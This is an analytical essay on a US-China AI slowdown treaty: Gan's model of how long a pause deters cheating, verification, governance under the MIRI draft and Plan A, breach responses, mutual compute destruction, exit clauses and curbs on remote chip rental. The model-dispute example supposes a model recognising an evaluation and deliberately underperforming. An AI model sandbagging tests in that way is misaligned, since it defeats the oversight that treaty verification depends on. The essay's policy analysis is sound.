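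Governments can begin developing less intrusive checks before they agree on any limits. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that CAISI and the industry jointly lead a consortium to build prototypes, provide hardware for testing them and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that American intelligence agencies improve their monitoring of foreign compute, and that the US use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures with Beijing. Chinese and American engineers could then try to defeat the same equipment at a test site with no valuable secrets, long before either government had to let it into a working data centre.

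## How long an agreement can hold before cheating pays

Discovering a breach helps only if the inspectors' government still has time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this time the response window and has modelled how it changes during a pause. In his main example, the pause remains worth keeping for about 19 months. After that, growing stocks of chips would let a cheating government catch up so quickly that the burden of deterring it would outweigh the pause's benefits.

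Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, which here stand for the United States and China. Gan calculates how fast each can advance and then whether either would gain by cheating.

### Compute and progress

Installed compute doubles every six months:

*K* = *K*₀ × 2^(*t*/6)

*K* is the compute a country has after *t* months, and *K*₀ is what it had at the start. Compute grows fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two. It keeps growing during a pause because the pause restricts how companies use their chips, not how many they install.

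Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all the engineering work in AI research, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader moves along the scale at this speed:

leader's speed = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

*F* is the leader's capability, and *x* is the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable, which is half at full speed. *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of research with models of capability *F*. It rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1, because better models help build their successors. Speed grows with the square root of compute, so a country needs four times the compute to double its speed. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, about 15 for the first half and three for the second.

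The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's speed = *a* × 2^(*t*/12) × *φ*(*f*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* × (*F* − *f*)

The part before the plus sign is progress from the follower's own research. *f* is the follower's capability, and *a* is how fast it could advance alone at the start if its models were at 0 on the scale. The factor 2^(*t*/12) doubles this speed every year, as compute quadruples, and *φ*(*f*)/*φ*(0) adjusts it for the quality of the follower's models. The part after the plus sign is diffusion, which is progress from copying the leader. *F* − *f* is the gap between the two countries, and *δ* is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by copying, which is 10.6% in Gan's main example. Diffusion stops when the follower catches up, because it then has nothing left to copy.

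### Why catching up takes 12 months

If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, makes this easier to see. Suppose the follower starts six steps behind and advances by one step a month, with 0.8 of a step coming from copying and 0.2 from its own research. The gap falls to about 3.5 steps after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine, and the follower draws level after about 12 months. The general formula is

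*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. In this example *u* is 4 and *δ* is 0.8/6, or 0.133, which gives 12 months.

Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and gives a guess of about a year for China to catch up if the United States halted. He worked backwards from these numbers to find how much of the follower's initial progress must come from copying. The share is 81% in his full model, where the follower's own research also accelerates. The simplified version gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one, so the share is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate of how far Chinese developers would fall behind without American work to follow also suggests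 that copying matters a great deal, but it is also a judgement, not a measurement.

The leader can slow the follower down. In the full model, halving diffusion through better security lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The leader could also stay just ahead indefinitely by putting under 1% of its compute into capability research, since the follower's own research is slow. But the follower would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

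### What each side gains from a pause

In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length reduces it only slightly more, to 27%. A leader pausing alone loses its lead after a year, but a mutual pause can continue, reducing the risk to 7% if it lasts two years and 2.3% if it lasts three.

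These estimates assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale can also end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a two-year mutual pause still leaves a 79% risk, because the other country eventually goes through the dangerous stage too. A pause might then need safety requirements that outlast it.

To find out whether governments would keep an agreement, Gan gives each possible outcome a value. Surviving is worth 1 to a country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

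| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other responds too late | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma that keeps Washington and Beijing racing today. Monitoring can change the result, because a government that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The cheating government then gets only the payoff from an ordinary race, which is 1.0.

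### The critical window

Suppose a cheating government has a probability *p* of being found out in time. On average it gets 3.2 − 2.2*p*, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating has no advantage once *p* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The amount of monitoring this takes depends on how long inspectors have. Gan measures monitoring as *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breach in progress. The chance of at least one detection in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* times *w* is 0.383. Deterrence therefore requires

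*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one detection every 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, inspectors have to detect cheating at twice that rate.

A mutual pause adds 1.5 to each government's payoff (2.5 instead of 1.0). Gan assumes that monitoring subtracts 27*m* from each country's payoff, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, detections a month. Deterring cheating requires exactly this much monitoring when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long. If the window is shorter, governments could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than accept the monitoring required.

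A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it is a low standard, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If each side insisted on keeping the other's chance of success below 10%, they would need 0.19 detections a month at the start, about three and a half times the highest rate either would accept. Governments that regard a breakout as a threat to their survival may well want that much protection. They would presumably also accept a higher rate, but no agreement in Gan's example meets this standard.

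### How growing compute shortens the window

While both sides comply, the gap in capability stays the same. But after two years each side has 16 times as much compute, so a secret project could do its own research four times as fast. Copying does not speed up, so the project's catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Detections a month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
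|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two governments would no longer agree to the monitoring they need. Neither has cheated or narrowed the gap by then, so tracking only the capability of their models would give no warning.

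A requirement to detect any breach within a year would be adequate on the treaty's first day but not for long. If the follower started cheating in month 12, it would catch up with the leader 8.61 months later. Inspectors who found the project after ten months would meet the requirement but be too late to prevent this. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier end to the pause.

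The closing date depends heavily on the other inputs. The table gives Gan's results when he changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
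| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Crossing the scale takes 36 months instead of 18 | 6.89 | 19.1 |

Halving the cost of monitoring is nearly enough to protect the whole 36-month pause in Gan's example. After month 31.8, a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended anyway. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start, because deterrence would then need a 13.79-month window and the follower can catch up in 12 months. Research on cheaper verification could therefore matter more than an extra month or two of American lead. Bureaucratic delay also shortens the agreement, by about four months for each month a government needs to restart its programme.

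Equal safety research also makes cheating less tempting. In Gan's simulation, a follower that matches the leader's safety work cuts the remaining risk of a three-year pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both governments are then willing to spend more on preventing cheating. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

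### Rivals that are more alike

A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. If it is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. This is less than its six-month lag because it has more compute now than the leader had when the leader made the same progress. Deterring cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's original price for monitoring, the two sides would never agree. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but the same formula implies it would hold for only about five months.

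If the two countries have equal capability, a cheater has no gap to close and moves ahead immediately. How long the agreement holds then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other side can no longer recover. If that lead is six months of full-speed progress, no agreement holds at the original monitoring cost. If it is 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

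Beijing may accept only a deal that lets China catch up with the United States in capability, compute or both. But the closer the two countries get, the more monitoring they need and the sooner the agreement becomes too expensive to enforce.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the values in the game rather than estimating them, and he describes the closing dates as conditional on his inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. His own checks show that the dates depend heavily on those values. In the game, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both sides pause and 40% if both race, but his simulation gives 2.3% and 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader fears a race so much that it would keep waiting even after discovering a breach. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. A race becomes safe enough to make the threat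 believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Assuming less danger does not make the agreement last longer either. If racing across the scale at full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. The 19-month result depends on governments fearing a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would refuse to race again.

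The inputs on AI progress in Gan's model are also weak evidence. The AI Futures Project supplied the estimates of the American lead, the catch-up time, the 18 months to cross the scale and the 75% risk. It offered the last two "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The model can show whether Plan A is consistent with the AI Futures Project's beliefs, but it cannot independently confirm them.

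Cheating by the leader gets less attention than cheating by the follower. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond to an American breakout at 12 months, although American compute also grows during the pause. If that window shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give Washington a decisive lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. The assumption that control would be divided equally after a race is just as questionable. A leader with more chips would probably win more than half, which makes a race less attractive to the follower and cheating more tempting. If the leader expects 55%, the agreement holds until month 10.8, and if it expects 60%, only until month 2.9.

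Even a successful breakout may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader but then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The game therefore describes a world where even a temporary lead is dangerous, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

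The model also has only two players, so it leaves out a third country that might buy chips and copy both. Good monitoring does not guarantee cooperation either, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will race even when an agreement could have worked. Gan proves that cooperation is possible under certain conditions but does not show that governments would choose it.

The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust than any of the dates. Gan proves that the window shrinks whenever the follower does some research of its own and compute keeps growing, however the governments value the outcomes. It also shrinks in every variation he tries that has a window at all. Doubling the time AI takes to cross the scale changes the closing date by less than a week. The proof does not show that the window shrinks if compute stops growing, so the growth of compute is the most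 important thing to examine in an actual proposal.

### Plan A's five-year pause

If compute doubled every six months during Plan A's pause, from about 2035 to 2040, each country would end the pause with about 1,000 times as much as it had at the start. Gan's equation then gives a catch-up time of roughly one month near the end of the pause, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of his original figure.

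But Plan A assumes slower growth. Forethought quotes a supplement to the plan in which the world's compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, or between threefold and about thirtyfold over five years. Gan's equation implies that at those rates, still starting from a catch-up time of 12 months, an agreement could hold for roughly three to eight years, so a five-year pause looks possible but far from safe.

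This result is too optimistic because the plan would publish nearly all research and let China catch up, which makes the formula for equal rivals a better guide. If 12 months of full-speed progress are decisive, that formula implies the agreement could hold for about 22 months at the faster growth rate and 60 months at the slower one. The pause would last until 2040 only in the best case.

Twelve months may also be far too long. Gan's example freezes AI at the bottom of his scale, whereas Plan A pauses near the top, where the same compute produces research ten times as fast. Forethought calculates that compute under Plan A would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than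 a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, which gives a smaller speedup, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Restarting a rival programme would be a poor response at any of these speeds.

Plan A partly addresses this problem, because Gan assumes that a cheat can use its entire research programme in secret, and tracing chips would make that harder. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equation gives this some support. With 1.5% of the follower's chips, a hidden project would do its own research at only about 12% of the normal speed, and would need nearly three years to catch up even if it could copy the leader as easily as before. If inspectors also sent every new chip to a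 monitored site, the hidden stock would not grow, and the time needed to catch up would not shrink over the years.

The remaining risk is that a government openly takes over its declared data centres and uses all its compute at once. Inspectors would probably notice quickly, but the other side would have to act within days or weeks. A harsher response than restarting the race would help deter this. In Gan's game, if a cheat who was caught received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. This reduces the monitoring needed by about a third, which is useful but small compared with a hundredfold increase in the speed of research.

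Limiting compute would do more. Forethought suggests banning new data centres and chip factories at first, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. The parties could add chips later if this proved too risky, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. But software improvements leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and may produce systems whose reasoning humans cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but it makes a good argument for starting with the one that is easier to reverse, particularly for governments that have never tested their ability to respond.

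Negotiators could also write the response window into the treaty. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from the permitted level of AI to a gravely dangerous one. The margin allows for error, since an estimated three years might turn out to be one. The parties could permit stronger models if they allowed each developer fewer chips, or more chips if the models were weaker. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, the parties would tighten the limits to restore the lost time. This addresses the weakness that Gan identifies, but it requires someone with the authority to order a company to give up chips or delete its best model.

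## Who decides, what follows a breach and how the slowdown ends

The MIRI draft gives that authority to a council of two governments, each able to block the other. Plan A leaves most decisions to national regulators, and if they disagree, the American president and Xi Jinping decide by phone.

### The Executive Council

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint a Director-General, who would serve four-year terms as head of a Coalition Technical Body. Day to day, the Technical Body would track chips, test models and propose changes to the thresholds.

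Both governments must agree to every new step by the Council, and either can veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change a training threshold, the permitted size of undeclared clusters or the limits on research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The developer shows inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The Technical Body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Each government could misuse this power to delay the other's companies, although the other could easily retaliate in the same way.

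Because neither government can outvote the other, short-term pressure is unlikely to loosen the rules, but they are equally hard to tighten. Training efficiency triples each year, so unless the draft's research ban slows that gain, a year of deadlock over lowering a threshold has the same effect as tripling the threshold. Negotiators could instead have thresholds fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments vote to keep them where they are.

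### The missing procedure in Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains in detail how each government would see and could destroy the other's compute, but hardly explains how the two would decide what to permit.

The critic's main example comes from the scenario itself. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. This would be very valuable, but safety checks rely on studying a model before anyone uses it, so they would mean little if the model kept changing afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, the scenario's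 governments ban whatever most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe.

The critic objects that governments can bargain and threaten without a treaty, and that an agreement should narrow what they fight about. The World Trade Organization's dispute system does this when it produces a different result from the one the balance of power would have produced. The critic also doubts that the omission of a procedure is an accident, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

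A Plan A co-author replied under the post that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The co-author thought open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing. Officials would be accepting a definite danger, a rival able to cripple their economy, to reduce one that seemed diffuse and uncertain, so they would want to know beforehand how the two sides would settle disputes.

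A loose deal may be better than none, but the critic's argument about getting it signed is stronger. The MIRI draft shows that it is possible to write a procedure. The draft has no tiebreaker either, but by default a large training run cannot start until both inspectors approve it. In the 2031 dispute, a similar rule would settle whether the Chinese company had to stop while the presidents argued.

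A rule that protects the US and Chinese governments from each other does not protect anyone else from the two acting together. Plan A promises that AI companies will not store some customers' conversations, but according to the critic, the full promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. The threat of destruction would not enforce even this promise, because the two governments could agree to drop it. The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, which would leave fewer companies and countries at the frontier.

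### Responses to a breach

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects a breach first sends a query. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If doubts remain, the Council can order a challenge inspection of the suspect site. The host has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

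If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

A serious flaw in this procedure is that it could let a government bomb a suspect data centre that it has no right to enter. The Council acts only by consensus, so the American or Chinese government, if accused, could veto an inspection on its own territory and any finding that it had broken the rules. But a Protective Action such as bombing needs no prior vote. Any party with credible evidence may take one as a last resort, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

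The Chemical Weapons Convention handles inspections better, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. With only two governments on a council, each could instead have a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse.

| Response | What makes it credible | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | It costs almost nothing | The accused gains several days to hide evidence |
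| Challenge inspection | It is quick and gives both sides facts | The host refuses, or fears spying |
| Suspending a run or model | Both sides can easily reverse it | A government complains in order to delay a competitor |
| Sanctions or loss of chips | Governments often use sanctions | They work slowly and hurt both economies |
| Resuming development | The responding country wants to keep up anyway | A false alarm restarts the race |
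| Sabotage or military strikes | States have attacked weapons programmes before | Two nuclear powers go to war |
| Mutual compute destruction | It could stop a cheat within hours | The country that enforces the deal loses its own compute too |

The harsh responses that could stop a determined cheat are hard to believe, and the milder, believable ones may not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

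To prevent escalation, the draft requires a government that attacks to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and forbids it to seek territory or regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to keep that promise after a strike on its own soil. Resuming development is a more believable response, but it only works while the response window is long enough.

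### Mutual compute destruction

Plan A relies on a harsher threat, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* lists among the ways to keep AI progress reversible. In Forethought's description, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States would do the same if China cheated. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, because the cheating country could otherwise rebuild quickly.

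The incentives differ from those of nuclear deterrence, which the name recalls. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation is meant to stop countries from attacking. Under Plan A, the country that attacks is the one enforcing the deal, so the same fear discourages enforcement. Mutual destruction might also leave China further behind the United States. According to Forethought, the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Each country also stores some chips beyond the other's reach, and the United States has 80% of all chips stored this way, while China has 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the US total to about a tenth.

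A government that considers the loss of its AI economy 30% as bad as total catastrophe would carry out the threat only if doing so reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 percentage points. Leaders who signed the deal because they feared superintelligence might expect a reduction that large, but their successors might not. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, carrying out the threat would also do more damage to the government's own country, so the threat would become less believable.

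Delay is another problem. If detection or destruction took days, a cheating country that had already disabled the shutdown mechanism could copy its models elsewhere or send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. A third advanced power would also complicate the threat. If Europe caught up and put some data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States could not destroy them all without China's help.

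To overcome hesitation, Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible but false alarms much more dangerous. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have nearly a 10% chance of destroying both AI economies by mistake within ten years. Automated strikes would also go against Trump and Xi's reported agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions.

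The LessWrong critic argues that false alarms are more likely with AI than with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can see it, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A government could also use the threat for other purposes. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by provoking mutual destruction.

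Governments could reduce these dangers by withholding the "continue" messages from a single site for a few days. This would do much less damage than bombing, and they could reverse a mistake. The accused might respond in kind, but both sides would still have most of their compute while they negotiated. Inspectors would need to test the mechanism regularly by switching off a few chips, because a cheat would probably disable it first.

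### A dispute over one model

Suppose the parties agree that a model exceeds the ceiling if it can complete at least half of a set of month-long AI research tasks without help. American evaluators give a new Chinese model 100 such tasks, and it completes 58. Chinese evaluators give it a different 100, and it completes 46. Washington says the model violates the agreement, and Beijing denies it.

Both teams may be honest. With 100 tasks, luck alone can move a score by ten points, and the Americans may have given the model better tools. But Washington might suspect that the model had recognised the Chinese test and deliberately done badly, while Beijing might suspect that the Americans wanted to hold back a competitor.

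Washington sends a query with its test records. Under the MIRI draft's timetable, Beijing acknowledges it within 36 hours and, by the fifth day, replies that the American tools gave the model unfair help. Suppose the treaty also lets the Director-General suspend a disputed model for 30 days. During a suspension, the company stops training the model and locks its parameters in a monitored data centre, while customers keep using an older model.

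A joint team then gives the model 400 new tasks, using tools that both governments have approved. The larger number of tasks reduces the margin of error to about five points. The model completes 56%, so its true score is probably between 51% and 61%. Beijing could accept the result and keep the model in storage until the ceiling rises.

If Beijing vetoes the finding instead, the suspension lapses on day 30 and the company can release the model. Washington could impose sanctions. It could also resume its own development or attack, but either would be an extreme response to a model six points over the limit. Under Plan A, the presidents would negotiate at this point.

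A better rule would keep the model suspended until both governments agreed to release it. Either government could then stop any rival model by complaining. To discourage this, the rule could require a government that complains to suspend its own most comparable model during the investigation. Washington, for example, would then complain only if it feared the Chinese model more than it valued its own.

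The parties should also agree on the number of test tasks before any particular model is in dispute. A legal model with a true score of 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching the ceiling by luck on 100 tasks, but only a 2.5% chance on 400. If inspectors tested ten such models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 86% with 100 tasks and 22% with 400. But the longer test needs hundreds of difficult tasks that no developer has seen, and experts would have to prepare them well in advance.

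### How the objective determines the exit

A slowdown can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a party leaves before then. Finke wants negotiators to make the first ending more likely, but they can only do so if they agree on the purpose. People worried about losing control of AI would want to wait for reliable alignment methods, while those worried about misuse would want safeguards that criminals could not defeat. A government worried about unemployment might be satisfied with a plan for displaced workers. All three could accept the same limit on compute and later disagree about when to lift it.

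None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined was written to end once a specified goal was achieved. He compares possible exit conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty each party keeps and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. The table gives his ratings for four of these conditions and adds what would happen if the parties disagreed.

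| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High | The limits end |
| Safety test | High | Medium | Medium | Low | It depends on who judges the test |
| Joint decision only | Medium | High | Low | Medium | The limits continue |
| Withdrawal by one party | Low | Low | High | Medium | One party leaves |

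A fixed end date is clear, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers can spend the final months preparing to race. Finke argues that governments that feared AI as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war would care most about accuracy. That favours a safety test, but nobody knows how to write a reliable one. In an experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the researchers opening the challenge to the public. Governments that had lifted their limits after the first result would have lifted them too soon.

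A council of experts could make the judgement instead, perhaps by estimating how much ending the limits would raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But governments might weigh the risks differently and would be reluctant to let the experts decide. Plan A would also rely on advice from AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if aligned systems advise in 2040 that making superintelligence safe will take until 2100, people should wait. Following that advice would be cautious, but if the same systems advised going ahead, governments would need independent evidence before trusting them.

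Finke proposes that the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for further development. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them expire.

This avoids writing the test now, but a government that wanted to race could reject both the conditions and the extension. The MIRI draft has the opposite default, with no end date and a review conference every three years. A government that thought the danger had passed would need the other's consent to lift the limits, and might withdraw if the other refused. The MIRI default is safer if governments are more likely to end the limits too early than too late. Either plan would run well past the 19 months in Gan's main example, so it would also have to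 restrain the growth of compute.

### Withdrawal and a sudden restart

Most treaties let a country leave, but other members do not always accept its reasons. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any member end the whole agreement by giving two years' notice, which Japan eventually did.

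Finke would let a country leave an AI agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events made this necessary. His main concern is that a country outside the agreement might start building a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months. If no outsider could reach the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. These rules are meant to stop a country from profiting by leaving. They might work against a small state, but nobody could peacefully force the United States or China to surrender its chips.

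They also mention controls that the parties could install in advance. Each government could hold a switch that would permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need licences that several countries had to renew regularly. Refusing to renew a licence would be much less dangerous than bombing a data centre, but a country planning to leave the agreement would have a strong reason to disable the controls first.

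If the locks failed, the race could resume with far more compute than before and all the algorithms that governments had banned but companies had published. Forethought adds that more companies and countries would be able to join, and that China would start from a much stronger position than it has today. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already is. If it were 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10% and progress would otherwise be gradual, a failed slowdown could make the world much less safe.

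Finke envisages raising the compute limit in steps, which can avoid a sudden jump in the compute companies use. If the stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year slowdown, companies would end it with 32 times as much compute. Lifting the limit all at once would let them use all of it immediately. Doubling the limit every six months instead would spread the increase over two and a half years, and the parties could stop after any step that revealed a new danger. Governments could likewise release banned algorithms one at a time.

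Raising the limits gradually does not help if the agreement collapses, because a government that has stopped obeying them will not wait for the next increase. Only limits on chip production from the start would help in that case.

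## Extending the limits to other countries

A country that never signed the agreement could also restart the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, they expect the next closest developer to reach the frontier "in a couple of years". Plan A and the MIRI draft would both last much longer than that, so either agreement would have to include other countries long before it achieved its purpose.

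A developer could continue forbidden work abroad by renting a foreign data centre, buying new chips, building on published models, or moving to a country without limits.

### Data centres abroad

About 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If the same share applies to the world's total stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, other countries have about three million, roughly 20 times what a 100-day training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need. No single government controls close to that amount. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large known concentrations of AI chips.

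The more immediate danger is that an American or Chinese company rents computing power abroad that it may not use at home. Chinese companies have already rented chips abroad to get around export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a US rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing time. Operators built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers, and these countries were soon among the top ten importers of AI chips.

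Host governments decide who may build on their territory, and Washington controls most of the chips through export licences. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department used these controls to close the rental loophole. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule treats linked data centres as one, and it covers access through intermediaries and by companies whose ultimate parent is in China. It also applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

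The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With the assumptions used earlier for hidden clusters (10^15 operations a second per chip, 40% utilisation), 750 chips running for 100 days would perform

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A Chinese company could therefore pass the MIRI draft's upper limit in 39 days without anyone needing a licence. It would need more than two years to match the compute used to train GPT-4, and over 50 years for Grok 4. The licensing threshold is far too high to enforce the MIRI limit, though it is low enough to keep frontier training out of foreign data centres.

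For a slowdown, a bigger gap is that the rule doesn't restrict American, French or Emirati customers. An agreement would have to require checks on what every large customer was computing, not only on where its owner was based. Host countries would also have to admit inspectors, because Washington can refuse to license new chips but can't see what the installed ones are doing. Malaysia has taken a small step towards this. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.
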